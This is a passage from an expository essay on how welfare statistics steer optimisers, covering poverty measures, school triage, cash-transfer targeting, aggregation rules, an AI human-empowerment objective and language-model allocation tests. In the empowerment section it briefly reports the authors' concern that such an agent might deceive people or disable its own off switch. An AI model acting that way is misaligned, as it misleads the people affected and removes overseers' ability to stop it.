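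| Allocation | People still poor | Sum of shortfalls (α = 1) | Sum of squared shortfalls (α = 2) | Sen index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any transfer | 10 | 5.000 | 2.990 | 0.0589 |
| Poorest first | 10 | 4.495 | 2.240 | 0.0494 |
| Richest first | 8 | 4.495 | 2.740 | 0.0493 |
| Split between the two | 9 | 4.495 | 2.245 | 0.0450 |

(Each shortfall is a fraction of the $20 line. Dividing the two sums by 100, the population, gives the index.)

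The headcount favours paying the richest first, the squared shortfalls favour paying the poorest first, and the poverty gap is the same for all three options. The last column shows Amartya Sen's poverty index, which combines the headcount, the average shortfall and inequality among the poor. It favours the split, because lifting one person out of poverty costs only 10 cents, while lifting a second would use up the rest of the budget.

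This government can only give money away, but Bourguignon and Fields note that taking from the poorest would reduce the headcount further. In their example, the ten people would have $110.10 between them after the transfer, enough to put five people at $20 and leave the other five with about $2 each. The headcount would fall to 5 instead of 8, by the same method the median maximiser used on the 101 people.

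But crossing a line can matter in itself. Fields and Bourguignon (1997), in *Discontinuous Losses from Poverty, Generalized Pα Measures, and Optimal Transfers*, cite Adam Smith's remark that a labourer in the Europe of his time would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. Someone a penny short of the price feels all of that shame. They therefore propose a fixed loss for being poor at all, added to the loss that grows with the shortfall. They consider measures that add up a loss for each poor person and in which an extra dollar matters more the poorer its recipient, and show that only those with such a jump at the line can ever favour a split budget.

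The best allocation then depends on the size of the jump. In the ten-person example, suppose each poor person's loss is the squared shortfall plus a fixed amount, on a scale where having no income gives a squared shortfall of 1. Of the three allocations in the table, the split is best if the fixed amount is between about 0.005 and 0.495. The poorest-first plan is best below that range, and the richest-first plan is best above it. A headcount is the extreme case, where only the fixed loss counts. Few people who care about the linen shirt would go that far, since that would mean hunger makes no difference.

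Another way to protect the poorest is to keep the headcount but restrict what the optimiser may do. Subramanian considers a rule that a poorer person must never receive less than a richer one. Under this rule, the government in the example could give 10 cents to the person at $19.90 only if the other nine poor people each got at least 10 cents. It could not afford to lift anyone else out of poverty, since the eight people at $10 would each have to receive $10.

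### Schools near the pass mark

Teachers can't transfer knowledge from one pupil to another, but they can choose which pupils to spend time with. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 gave American schools a reason to consider that choice. It required every state to test pupils in reading and maths and publish the share who were "proficient", meaning they scored above a line set by the state. Schools that kept missing their targets faced sanctions, and the targets were due to rise to 100% by 2014.

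Neal and Schanzenbach (2007), in *Left Behind By Design*, model a school that can give each pupil some extra teaching, *e*, at a cost of *c* per unit. A pupil's score is the sum of ability *a*, extra teaching and a random error. The school chooses the amounts of extra teaching that minimise

$$\Psi\!\left(\sum_i F(\bar t - e_i - a_i)\right) + c\sum_i e_i,$$

where *t̄* is the pass mark, *F* gives each pupil's probability of failing, and Ψ is the penalty for the expected number of failures. An extra hour with a pupil is worth its cost only if it changes that pupil's chance of passing by enough. For someone far below the line, or far above it, an hour changes the chance very little. The school may therefore give no extra help to pupils at either end. Among those it does help, the weakest get the most.

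To test this, Neal and Schanzenbach used data from Chicago, where the state test began to carry serious consequences in 2002. They sorted fifth-graders into ten groups by their third-grade scores, with roughly 2,000 pupils in each group a year. They used the results of pupils tested in 2001 to predict each group's fifth-grade scores, and compared those predictions with the actual scores from 2002.

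The third to ninth groups did better than predicted in both subjects. The sixth group gained the most, just under 0.1 standard deviations in reading and just over 0.13 in maths. The bottom two groups did not gain. Three of their four estimates were negative, although only one, a fall of about 0.04 standard deviations in maths for the lowest group, was statistically significant. Before the reform these pupils had less than a 10% chance of reaching either standard. Average scores in the city rose, so the average alone would have shown only an improvement.

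A comparison of fifth-graders in 2004 and 2005, who had all taken their tests under the new law, showed no such pattern. This makes it less likely that the 2002 result merely reflects how pupils of different abilities usually progress. But Neal and Schanzenbach did not observe teachers' effort, and they acknowledge that schools might instead have chosen lessons that suited the middle of the class. The third group's gains also fit the model poorly, because those pupils had only a modest chance of passing.

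Reports from individual schools supply some of the missing evidence about intentions. Neal and Schanzenbach cite a newspaper account in which a staff member at a middle school in Rockville, Maryland, described what the principal told teachers to do. They were to cross off the pupils who would never pass, then those who would pass if tested the next day, and concentrate on the rest. Researchers found similar practices, which they call educational triage, in schools in England, Texas and Chicago.

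Chicago's earlier reforms, introduced in 1996, show what happens when the line is lower. Fifth-graders mattered mainly for their school's pass rate, and the gains were again in the middle. Sixth-graders also had to reach a much lower score to avoid summer school, and even those in the bottom tenth had almost a 20% chance of reaching it in each subject. They tended to gain more than the fifth-graders at every level of ability, with some evidence of gains in the lowest tenth. Teachers may not account for all of the extra gains, because the threat of summer school also gave pupils a reason to work harder. In the version published in 2010, Neal and Schanzenbach conclude that when the standard changes, teachers shift attention towards pupils near the new line.

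If schools focus on pupils close to the pass mark, a more demanding standard can hurt the pupils it is meant to help, because it puts more of them out of reach. Lauen and Gaddis (2016), in *Accountability Pressure, Academic Standards, and Educational Triage*, tested this in North Carolina, which made its maths standard harder in 2006 and its reading standard harder in 2008. After the changes, low achievers fell further behind both high achievers and pupils near grade level. One remedy is to set several thresholds. Some states gave schools partial credit for pupils who missed proficiency but passed a lower threshold, so that more pupils were within reach of a score that counted.

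### Why some schools did not neglect the weakest

Other studies of the same law found little neglect of the weakest pupils. The largest discussed here, *Achievement Trade-Offs and No Child Left Behind* (Ballou and Springer, 2009), used more than two million test records from seven states between 2002 and 2006. (A later version is *Has NCLB Encouraged Educational Triage?* (2017).) In those years the law counted results from some grades but not others, so Ballou and Springer could compare the same grade in years when its results counted and years when they did not. They measured maths progress from autumn to spring with a separate test. Except in Idaho, this test did not affect a school's rating, so schools had little reason to coach pupils for it.

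For each school, Ballou and Springer identified the marginal pupil, the last one, counting down from the strongest, who had to pass for the school to meet its target. If schools practised triage, pupils close to this one should have gained most when results counted, especially in schools likely to miss their targets. They found no such pattern. In every grade except the third, progress generally improved when results counted, and it shifted from stronger pupils towards weaker ones. The lowest achievers lost ground in some of the earlier grades, most consistently the fourth, but gained in the sixth grade and above.

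The results for eighth-graders are the hardest to reconcile with the Chicago model. Neal and Schanzenbach argued that a school has no incentive to help an eighth-grader who reads at a fifth-grade level, because one year is too short to reach proficiency and the pupil will then move to another school. Ballou and Springer found that low achievers improved most in that grade. However, only one of their seven states began counting eighth grade during the study, so this result rests on limited data.

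Research on single states is similarly mixed. *The influence of an NCLB accountability plan* (Springer, 2008) found that pupils below the line in failing schools made larger gains than expected, and not at the expense of high performers. *Status versus growth*, which used ten years of data from North Carolina, found little or no evidence that failing schools ignored pupils far below the line. In Texas, schools directed maths resources to particular pupils but also made broad changes that helped very low achievers, according to *Madame Secretary Demands Triage, Randy Reback Delivers* (Eduwonkette, 2008), a summary of Reback's research.

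The studies probably disagree partly because their weakest pupils were at different distances from the pass mark. In Chicago almost none of the bottom fifth could expect to pass, while the average pupil in Ballou and Springer's sample had about an 80% chance in the lower grades. The North Carolina results fit this explanation, since the gaps widened when the state raised its standards.

Slack may also matter. Ballou and Springer note that helping one pupil must harm another only if a school already uses its time and money as well as it can. A school that starts using wasted hours can help everyone. The median calculation excludes this possibility because it fixes the total at *B*. Schools are also weak optimisers. They teach in groups, and few could calculate the value of an hour with each child. In Ballou and Springer's data, the schools most likely to face sanctions did not respond most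 strongly to the law, and in some comparisons they responded least.

How officials choose schools for intervention can also change the incentive. From 2011, the federal government let states replace the law's core requirements with their own plans for schools where disadvantaged groups were doing badly. Kentucky combined several of these groups into one large category when it selected its "Focus Schools", and gave those schools detailed guidance on planning whole-school improvements. In *The Effects of School Reform Under NCLB Waivers*, Bonilla and Dee (2017) compared schools just on either side of the selection cut-off and found that the programme raised maths achievement by 17% and reading by 9%. They suggest that the broad category may have given schools less reason to target a few pupils.

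In Michigan, however, Hemelt and Jacob (2016) used a similar comparison to study the same federal policy and found no noticeable effect on achievement, either in schools selected for large gaps between groups or in the lowest-performing schools. A measure that discourages triage does not by itself give a school the means to improve, and Kentucky's planning guidance may have mattered as much as its choice of category.

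### Cash transfers and a stronger optimiser

A computer that allocates cash isn't bound by a school's habits, and can set a separate payment for every household. But it lacks data on household incomes, which Bourguignon and Fields assumed the government in their model had. Surveys typically reach only one household in 10,000 to 100,000, so programmes have to predict who is poor from things officials can check, such as assets and housing.

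In *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues (2025) used machine learning to design payments of this kind for 23 countries that contain half of the world's extremely poor people. For each country, they trained the system on 60% of the households in a national survey and tested it on the rest. The system had 40 to 411 facts about each household. It chose payments to minimise either the poverty gap or the poverty rate, which is the share of people living on less than $2.15 a day.

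The two objectives direct money differently, even when nobody's consumption is known for certain. Write *Y* for a household's consumption, *x* for what officials know about it, *t* for its payment and *c* for the poverty line. For a small increase in the payment,

$$\text{fall in expected gap} \;\propto\; P(Y+t<c \mid x), \qquad \text{fall in expected rate} \;\propto\; f(c-t \mid x),$$

where *f* is the density of consumption, so the second expression measures how many similar households are just below the line after the payment. An optimiser that minimises the gap sends money to households that are most likely to be poor still. One that minimises the rate sends it wherever a little more money would carry the most people over the line, just as the school in Neal and Schanzenbach's model looks for pupils whose chance of passing is easiest to change.

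Suppose that in one village 90 of every 100 people are below the poverty line, but only one of them is within a dollar of it. In a second village, 30 of every 100 are below the line, and ten of them are within a dollar of it. Giving everyone a dollar lifts one person per hundred out of poverty in the first village and ten in the second, so it lowers the poverty rate more in the second. But it reduces the poverty gap, the total amount by which people fall short of the line, more in the first village, by about $90 per hundred people compared with somewhat less than $30.

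Bourguignon and Fields had shown that a rate-minimising system with perfect information pays only the "richest poor". Sahoo and colleagues prove that uncertainty does not reliably remove the problem. They call a set of policies weakly equitable if a larger budget never reduces anybody's payment and each increase in the budget gives groups that are worse off after earlier payments at least as much as better-off groups. They prove that, for the poverty rate and a broad class of other non-convex objectives, the best policy fails this test in some populations. (An objective is convex here if each extra dollar reduces the loss by no more than the one before it.) In other populations, minimising the rate can be equitable and even give the same payments as minimising the gap.

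Sahoo and colleagues prefer the poverty gap as the loss function, the quantity the system minimises. When officials have only imperfect information about consumption, minimising the gap always gives a weakly equitable policy. That policy also minimises the highest poverty rate among groups of households with the same observable characteristics. This is because, as the first expression above shows, the system keeps paying the group most likely to be poor until another group's risk is just as high.

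Across the 23 countries, the system that minimised the gap with freely varying payments was slightly cheaper at reducing the poverty rate than the one designed to minimise the rate. The researchers had expected the fairness of minimising the gap to be a disadvantage when they judged the policies by the poverty rate. The gap-minimising system could bring the rate down to 1% in every country for an estimated $170 billion a year. That is 59% of the cost of a common method that predicts each household's average consumption and pays a fixed amount to those below a cut-off, and 19% of the cost of paying everyone $2.15 a day.

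The rate-minimising system did worse because it had to estimate how many people in every kind of household were just below the poverty line, and errors in those estimates misdirected money. The gap-minimising system had an easier statistical problem because it needed only quantiles of consumption, which standard neural networks estimate well. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that governments could minimise the gap and still report progress as a poverty rate, which the public finds easier to understand.

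This advantage depends on the system having limited data. With accurate data on every household's consumption, the cheapest way to reduce the poverty rate would be a policy designed to do so, and that policy would pay the richest of the poor. Larger surveys, or data from satellites and mobile phones, could therefore make the poverty rate both more effective and more unfair as an objective. Better data would also weaken the case for the poverty gap, because with perfect information that objective gives no reason to pay the poorest person before someone just below the line. A government with very accurate data would need an objective that gives extra weight to large shortfalls, such as the squared gap, to ensure that money reached the poorest first.

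## Other ways of combining people's welfare, and whom each neglects

Suppose an optimiser has 30 units of a resource to divide among five people who start with nothing. Four gain one unit of welfare from each unit they receive. The fifth might gain 3 units of welfare from each, or only 0.1. The aggregation rule determines how much the fifth person receives and how much is left for the other four.

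### Sums and the utility monster

The simplest rule adds up everyone's welfare, $\sum_i u_i$. For a fixed group of people, it ranks outcomes in the same order as the mean. It counts a unit of welfare equally whoever has it, so it treats a policy as an improvement whenever the winners gain more in total than the losers lose.

If the fifth person gains 3 units of welfare from each unit of resource, the optimiser gives that person everything, which brings total welfare to 90 and leaves the other four with nothing. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick called such a being a "utility monster" and argued that its mere possibility counts against utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total welfare. Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman suggested in 2020 that digital minds could become real utility monsters, because they might be cheap to run and live through hundreds of subjective years in a short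 time.

The result is less extreme if people gain less from each extra unit of resource than from the last. Suppose welfare is the square root of resources for four people and three times the square root for the fifth. The sum is then highest when the fifth person has 20.8 units and the others have 2.3 each. Because of such diminishing gains, d'Aspremont and Gevers note, maximising the sum of welfare can lead to a fairly equal division of income. But it does so only when equality raises total welfare, and the sum doesn't depend on how that total is divided between people.

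If the fifth person gains only 0.1 from each unit, the optimiser gives them nothing, because raising their welfare by one unit would take 10 units of resource. The sum also doesn't determine how the other four divide the 30 units, so one of them could have all 30.

One way to stop a utility monster from dominating is relative utilitarianism, which rescales each person's welfare so that their worst available outcome counts as 0 and their best as 1, then adds up the results. In the example, everyone's best outcome is to receive all 30 units, so each unit adds 1/30 to the total whoever gets it. The rule no longer favours the monster, but it rates every division as equally good.

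The results of rescaling also depend on which options are available. Suppose Ana's welfare would be 10 under option A and 8 under option B, while Ben's would be 2 under A and 10 under B. If these are the only options, each scores 1 for one person and 0 for the other, so they tie. If option C, which would leave both people at 0, is also available, the rescaled totals become 1.2 for A and 1.8 for B, so adding an option that nobody wants has made B win. The economist Kenneth Arrow raised this objection. Anyone who controls the list of options could exploit this dependence.

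### Products and power means

Another rule multiplies people's welfare levels together, $\prod_i u_i$. It compares proportional changes, so doubling one person's welfare makes up for halving another's. John Nash proposed it in 1950 as a solution to bargaining problems, with each person's welfare measured from the status quo. Tripling the scale on which we measure one person's welfare triples every product, so the ranking stays the same. The optimiser therefore gives everyone 6 units of resource in both examples. This leaves the utility monster with a welfare of 18, and the person who is hard to help with a welfare of 0.6.

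The product needs an agreed baseline, and it is no use for comparing outcomes that leave somebody below it. It can also justify a large loss to one person for a tiny gain to somebody close to the baseline. An optimiser would reduce one person's welfare from 10 to 5 to raise another's from 0.01 to 0.03, because tripling one factor outweighs halving the other.

The product ranks outcomes in the same order as the geometric mean, which is one of the power means described earlier. If person *i* gains $a_i$ units of welfare from each unit of resource, the division that maximises a power mean with *p* below 1 gives that person an amount

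$$x_i \propto a_i^{\,p/(1-p)}.$$

If an optimiser maximises a power mean of people's welfare with an exponent *p* between 0 and 1, people who turn resources into welfare more efficiently get more resources. When *p* is 0, everyone gets the same amount. When *p* is negative, people who use resources less efficiently get more. Suppose digital minds as a group could turn resources into welfare 1,000 times as efficiently as humanity. Maximising a power mean of the two groups' total welfare would give humanity about 0.1% of all resources if *p* were ½, and half if *p* were 0.

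These formulas assume that welfare has a meaningful zero and that nobody is below it. Economists usually require a ranking to stay the same when we change the unit of measurement, just as a ranking of weights shouldn't depend on whether we use grams or kilograms. If welfare can be negative, this requirement rules out some plausible ways of giving priority to the worse-off. Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, replies that the requirement conflates two cases. If every number doubles, everybody's welfare may really have doubled, or we may only have halved the unit. A ranking could reasonably change in the first case but not in the second.

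### Rules based on rank

A rank-weighted sum gives each person a weight that depends on their position:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \lambda_k\, u_{(k)},$$

where $u_{(k)}$ is the welfare of the *k*-th worst-off person. If the weights never rise from the worst-off to the best-off, the rule belongs to what economists call the generalised Gini family. With five people, the weights might be 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1.

The average of the worst few per cent is a special case that gives equal weight to everyone up to a cut-off and none to anyone above it. Financial analysts use the same calculation to measure the risk of large losses. It depends less on one person's measured welfare than the minimum does, because the minimum puts all the weight on the lowest position. Leximin also puts all the weight there, except when breaking ties.

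The next table shows the best division of the 30 units under each rule. In each cell, the first number is the fifth person's welfare and the second is the welfare of each of the other four.

| Rule | Fifth person gains 3 per unit | Fifth person gains 0.1 per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 90 and 0 | 0 and an average of 7.5 |
| Power mean, *p* = ½ | 38.6 and 4.3 | 0.07 and 7.3 |
| Product | 18 and 6 | 0.6 and 6 |
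| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 11.4 and 6.6 | 1.3 and 4.2 |
| Rank weights 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 6.9 and 6.9 | 0 and 7.5 |
| Average of the worst two | 6.9 and 6.9 | 0 and 7.5 |
| Minimum or leximin | 6.9 and 6.9 | 2.1 and 2.1 |

The rank-weighted sum gives everyone the same welfare in the first example and abandons the fifth person in the second. Its choices switch abruptly because it is a plain weighted sum as long as people's welfare ranking stays the same. With these weights, a utility monster that gained more than 3.5 units of welfare from each unit of resource would again receive all the resources.

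Maximising the average welfare of the two worst-off people can also leave the worst-off person with nothing, even though the rule seems designed to protect them. If the fifth person has 0 and everyone else has 7.5, the two lowest levels average 3.75. This ranks above an outcome where everyone has 2.1, because the average there is only 2.1. The rule adds the two lowest levels together, so a large enough gain in one can outweigh a loss in the other. In this example, the fifth person gets nothing once raising their welfare takes more than four times the resources needed to raise somebody else's by the same amount.

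Maximising the minimum does protect the fifth person, but it uses 21.4 of the 30 units on them and leaves the other four with welfare of 2.1 each instead of 7.5. If the fifth person gained only 0.001 from each unit, equalising would use 29.9 units on them and leave all five people at about 0.03. If no amount of resource could help the fifth person, the minimum would be 0 under every allocation, so the objective would give no weight to helping the others. Leximin would then give the other four 7.5 each.

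The rules also differ on the two fairness conditions that the median fails. "Mild form" means the weaker version of Pigou–Dalton mentioned earlier. The row for rank-weighted sums applies when every weight is positive and each is smaller than the one before.

| Rule | Strong Pareto | Pigou–Dalton | What must be measurable across people | Who can be sacrificed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum or mean | Yes | Mild form only | Sizes of gains and losses | People who are costly to help |
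| Power mean, *p* below 1 | Yes, if everyone is above zero | Yes | Levels on a common scale with a meaningful zero | People who are costly to help if *p* is near 1; everyone else if *p* is very low |
| Product | Yes, if everyone is above the baseline | Yes, if levels are comparable | Proportional gains from a baseline | Better-off people, for tiny gains near the baseline |
| Rank-weighted sum | Yes | Yes | Levels and sizes of gains | People who are costly to help, beyond a threshold |
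| Average of the worst few per cent | No | Mild form only | Levels and sizes of gains | Everyone above the cut-off, and costly people below it |
| Minimum | No | Mild form only | Levels | Everyone above the worst-off |
| Leximin | Yes | Yes | Levels | Everyone above the worst-off |

### Harsanyi's argument for the sum

Utilitarians accept the sum's treatment of people who are costly to help partly because of a theorem John Harsanyi published in 1955. It assumes that each person ranks risky prospects by expected utility, that society does the same, and that society prefers one prospect to another whenever everyone does. Society must then rank prospects by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

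In the earlier choice between a coin toss for 70 or 30 and a certain 49 each, everyone prefers the toss. The theorem excludes rules that override such a unanimous preference, such as the minimum, which favours the certain 49, and any other rule that favours equality strongly enough to reject the toss.

Harsanyi also argued from a thought experiment in which someone chooses between societies without knowing which person they will be. *Justice After Identity* (2026) explains that a chooser who has an equal chance of being anyone and maximises expected utility will choose the society with the highest average, rather than the one best for its worst-off member. John Rawls used a similar device to argue for priority to the worst-off, but he denied that the chooser should assume equal chances. Choosing between these societies without knowing who you will be therefore requires a further assumption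 about risk.

Someone who gives priority to the worst-off can also reject the unanimity condition and judge policies by their outcomes, as Adler does. On this view, the loser's earlier chance of winning the toss does not improve the outcome. Neither side has a decisive argument. The theorem shows what must be given up to favour equality, and people disagree about whether that is worthwhile.

Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, question how far the theorem supports the averages that economists use. The theorem shows that society should use some set of weights, but not which ones. If we multiply the numbers for Ana's utility by ten and divide her weight by ten, the weighted sum stays the same, so the theorem doesn't determine how much a gain to Ana counts against a loss to Ben.

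Applied economists often avoid the problem by working out how much money each person could pay after a policy change and still be as well off as before, then taking the mean. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey cite an argument by Backus and colleagues that this mean implicitly gives more weight to people with high incomes. The mean can also rank policies in a circle, so that each appears better than the one before it. This makes it a poor objective for an optimiser, which might cycle through the policies indefinitely.

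Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey propose combining people's choices instead of their utilities. If 60% of people would choose policy A and 40% policy B, and everyone has equal weight, the planner chooses A with 60% probability. This doesn't require comparing utilities between people, and it provides a basis for judging policies by the median gain or any other quantile. The median still doesn't reflect losses at the bottom, however, and Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey recommend reporting it alongside the mean.

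### The weights that governments use

The World Bank's *The prosperity gap* describes how, from 2013, the Bank tracked "shared prosperity" through growth in the average income of the poorest 40% of each country's population. This is like averaging over the worst-off few per cent, but with a higher cut-off. The Bank later acknowledged that this measure gives more weight to the richer people within the bottom 40%. Suppose that group consists of two people, on $2 and $8 a day. A 10% rise for the person on $8 raises the group's average income by 8%, while a 10% rise for the person on $2 raises it by only 2%.

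The Bank has replaced this measure with the prosperity gap, the average factor by which people's incomes would have to rise to reach a set standard. The standard was originally $25 a day, and Our World in Data's *Prosperity gap* (2026) gives the current figure as $28. If *y* is a person's daily income in dollars, the gap is

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{28}{y_i}.$$

Someone on $2 a day contributes 14 to the sum, and someone on $28 contributes 1. Lowering the gap is the same as raising the harmonic mean of income, so the Bank has in effect adopted a power mean with *p* = −1. The poorest people now count most, but errors in measuring their incomes also count most. A person recorded as living on 10 cents a day contributes as much as 280 people on $28.

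In October 2024 Haddad, Nguyen and Wu announced the last edition of the old database in its existing form. The Bank paired the new measure with a count of countries with high inequality. Before the change, Max Lawson of Oxfam told Devex that the proposed indicators risked implying that inequality was acceptable in 90% of countries.

Governments that compare the costs and benefits of a project can also weight them by income. A common formula multiplies a small gain by

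$$\left(\frac{\text{median income}}{\text{recipient's income}}\right)^{\mu},$$

where μ, the elasticity of marginal utility, measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as people become richer. For its discount rate, which compares present with future benefits, the British finance ministry assumes that μ is 1. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* also cites estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. If officials used these values to weight today's incomes, a pound for someone on a fifth of the median income would count as 5, about 8 or about 11 pounds. The World Bank's prosperity gap implies a μ of 2, which would make it 25.

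In early 2026, the Treasury published a new edition of the Green Book, its guide to appraising public spending (Dunton 2026, *Treasury unveils streamlined Green Book guidance*). It encourages officials more strongly to use distributional weights where relevant, according to Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger*. London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review* explains that the new edition also treats value for money as a balanced judgement that no single headline figure can determine.

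In the United States, a 2023 revision of Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guide to analysing regulations, allowed agencies to weight costs and benefits by income. The government withdrew the revision in 2025.

An optimiser could misuse such weights if officials calculated them only once, from people's starting incomes. A person who began on a fifth of the median would still have a weight of 5 after becoming rich, so the optimiser would keep sending them money. The weights are suitable for judging small changes, but an optimiser that makes large ones has to recalculate them as incomes change.

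### Counting people's options

An AI agent's objective could also be based on what people are able to do. Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* that an agent should increase people's power to reach a wide range of possible goals, without trying to guess which goals they actually have.

The agent first estimates the probability, *V*, that a person would reach each possible goal if they pursued it. The estimate allows for the person's mistakes, limited information and expectations about others. The agent then squares these probabilities, adds them up and takes the logarithm to base 2:

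$$W = \log_2 \sum_{g} V_g^{\,2}.$$

The result measures the person's power in bits. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit, and someone with eight has 3 bits. Squaring favours reliable options. If four goals each have a 50% chance of success, their squared probabilities add up to 1, the same as for a single certain goal.

The agent gives each person a score of $-2^{-W}$ and adds up the scores. A person with no choice has 0 bits and scores −1. A person with 1 bit scores −½, and the score approaches 0 as power grows. Because $2^{-W}$ is 1 divided by the effective number of options, the sum has the same form as the World Bank's prosperity gap, with options in place of income. The full objective also discourages the agent from trading people's power now against their power later.

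Suppose Ana and Ben have 1 bit of power each, so each scores −½ and the total is −1. If the agent takes away Ana's last choice, her score falls to −1. Ben's score stays below 0 however much power he gains, so no gain to him can bring the total back up to −1.

Gains to two people can, however. If Ben and Carl each go from two options to eight, each of their scores rises by ⅜. Together they gain ¾, which outweighs Ana's loss of ½. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, give the exact limit. They replace $2^{-W}$ with $2^{-\xi W}$, where a higher ξ gives more protection to people with little power. A person's last binary choice is then safe from any gains to *k* others who start with 1 bit each, provided that

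$$k \le 2^{\xi} - 1.$$

At ξ = 1, the value in the 2025 proposal, this protects Ana against only one other person. Protecting her against a million would take a ξ of about 20. The objective would then behave almost like the minimum, and maximising it could likewise mean spending nearly everything on someone who is very hard to help. Heitzig and Potham accept that even the concern for inequality at ξ = 1 may seem extreme, and defend it by appeal to minimal individual rights.

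They also acknowledge that the agent might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them to coordinate, or disable its own off switch if it judged itself very useful. They have the agent favour high-scoring actions without always choosing the highest, partly because the measure may miss important aspects of power.

Their 2025 experiment used a small grid in which a locked door blocked one simulated human. In all five training runs the agent learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. With only one human in the grid, the experiment couldn't test how the objective divides power between people.

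### How language models divide resources

A language model that hands out resources applies some aggregation rule even if nobody has given it one. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, tested 20 models as allocators. Each model assigned a series of maths and general-knowledge questions to 12 recipients, which were smaller language models of varying ability. The number of tasks a recipient received stood for its welfare. The score was

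$$(1 - \text{Gini}) \times \text{return},$$

where the Gini coefficient measured inequality in the number of tasks, and the return was the number of correct answers divided by the cost of producing them.

| Allocator | Equality (1 − Gini) | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest tasks first | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Highest returns first | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best model) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
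| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-5-High (worst model) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

Random choice outscored 15 of the 20 models. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian tendency, favouring output over equality, but the returns suggest that the models were simply poor at allocating. No model achieved 60% of the return of the simple rule that favoured the most productive recipients, so the models accepted a lot of inequality without getting much output for it. Some of the lowest-scoring models relied heavily on the recipients' initial ratings and gave too little weight to their actual results.

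Shi and colleagues scored allocators by multiplying equality by return, so that an allocator couldn't score well by pursuing one and neglecting the other. But a rule that simply favoured high returns scored higher than every model, even though it divided tasks very unequally.

Small changes to the instructions altered the models' priorities. Limiting DeepSeek-V3 to one-sentence explanations lowered its equality score from 0.59 to 0.45. Threatening models with penalties for inequality raised their equality scores by 0.08 on average and lowered their returns by about 6. These models date from 2025, and their recipients had no welfare to gain or lose, so the results are weak evidence about how current models would treat people.

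*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6-Terra, but asked them to judge their own share. Each model took the place of one of four people dividing ten items and answered the same questions as 150 human participants. The models' answers matched the humans' between 55% and 67% of the time, and the more advanced models did no better than the smaller ones. Models were more likely than people to insist on an envy-free division, in which nobody prefers another person's share to their own. They almost never agreed to a swap that would help someone else but leave them worse off, though people sometimes did.

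Envy-freeness is attractive as a standard for allocators because it doesn't require comparing welfare between people. Each person only compares the shares by their own values. But the standard makes no allowance for someone who needs more to reach the same level of welfare.

### Floors and several statistics at once

A designer can limit the harm from any of these rules by adding a floor. Suppose the optimiser maximises the sum but must keep each of the five people's welfare at 5 or above. In the utility monster example, it then spends 20 units on the other four and gives the monster 10, and total welfare falls from 90 to 50.

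Meeting the same floor takes many more units when someone is hard to help. If the fifth person gains 0.1 from each unit, a floor of 1 uses 10 units on that person and leaves the others with an average of 5. A floor of 2 uses 20 units and leaves them with 2.5. A floor of 3 would need 42 units, more than the 30 available. Heitzig and Potham mention that a rule against any fall in their measure of human power might likewise be impossible to follow.

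The designer then has to decide what the optimiser should do when it can't meet the floor. With a large penalty for each unit of shortfall, the optimiser can still choose a policy, but big enough gains elsewhere can outweigh the penalty. Few policies can guarantee that nobody will fall below the floor, so the designer must also choose an acceptable probability of that happening. Limiting this probability doesn't limit how far below the floor people might fall.

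Another safeguard is to require several statistics to improve at once. This makes gaming harder but not impossible. Suppose the welfare of five people changes from 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 to 2.1, 2.1, 7, 9 and 10. The mean, the median and the minimum all rise, although the second person loses almost half of their welfare.

Adding more statistics would catch this case, but each one could also make the optimiser reject useful reforms. If the top level were on the list, the optimiser would reject a tax that took 1 unit from the person at 10 and gave 3 units to the person at 2. If officials instead weigh the statistics against each other, they must decide how large a gain in one justifies a loss in another. That decision is itself an aggregation rule, though perhaps an unwritten one.

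A person can suffer a serious loss without changing the complete list of welfare levels. If the person at 2 and the person at 10 swap levels, one of them loses 8 units of welfare, but the mean, the minimum and every quantile stay the same.

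## Raising the figure by changing who is counted

An optimiser can raise many welfare statistics by removing badly-off people from the calculation, without improving anyone's life. If the two lowest of the five people at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 are no longer counted, the median and the mean both rise from 6 to 8, and the minimum rises from 2 to 6. The sum falls from 30 to 24, so an optimiser maximising the sum would not gain by removing them.

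People can disappear from the figures in three ways. Officials can leave them out of the data, for instance by excusing them from a test. People can leave the group being measured, as workers do when they lose their jobs and drop out of the wage statistics. Or the optimiser's actions can affect who exists, through deaths and births.

### Pupils who miss the test

In the 1990s Texas rated its schools largely by pass rates, and its system became a model for No Child Left Behind. Schools could exempt some pupils from the test, such as those in special education. Suppose a school needs a pass rate of 70%, and 68 of its 100 pupils would pass. If it exempts three who would fail, its pass rate rises to 68 out of 97, or 70.1%. The school meets its target without any extra teaching, whereas concentrating on pupils near the pass mark would at least teach those pupils something.

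Some pupils have good reasons not to sit a test, so a high exemption rate is weak evidence that a school is manipulating its rating. Texas judged separate groups of pupils as well as the whole school, so exempting a weak pupil helped a school's rating more in some groups than in others. In *Tinkering Toward Accolades*, Cullen and Reback (2006) used such differences in incentives to test for manipulation. They compared changes in exemption rates across groups within schools, across schools, and across versions of the rating rules, and found a moderate degree of strategic behaviour.

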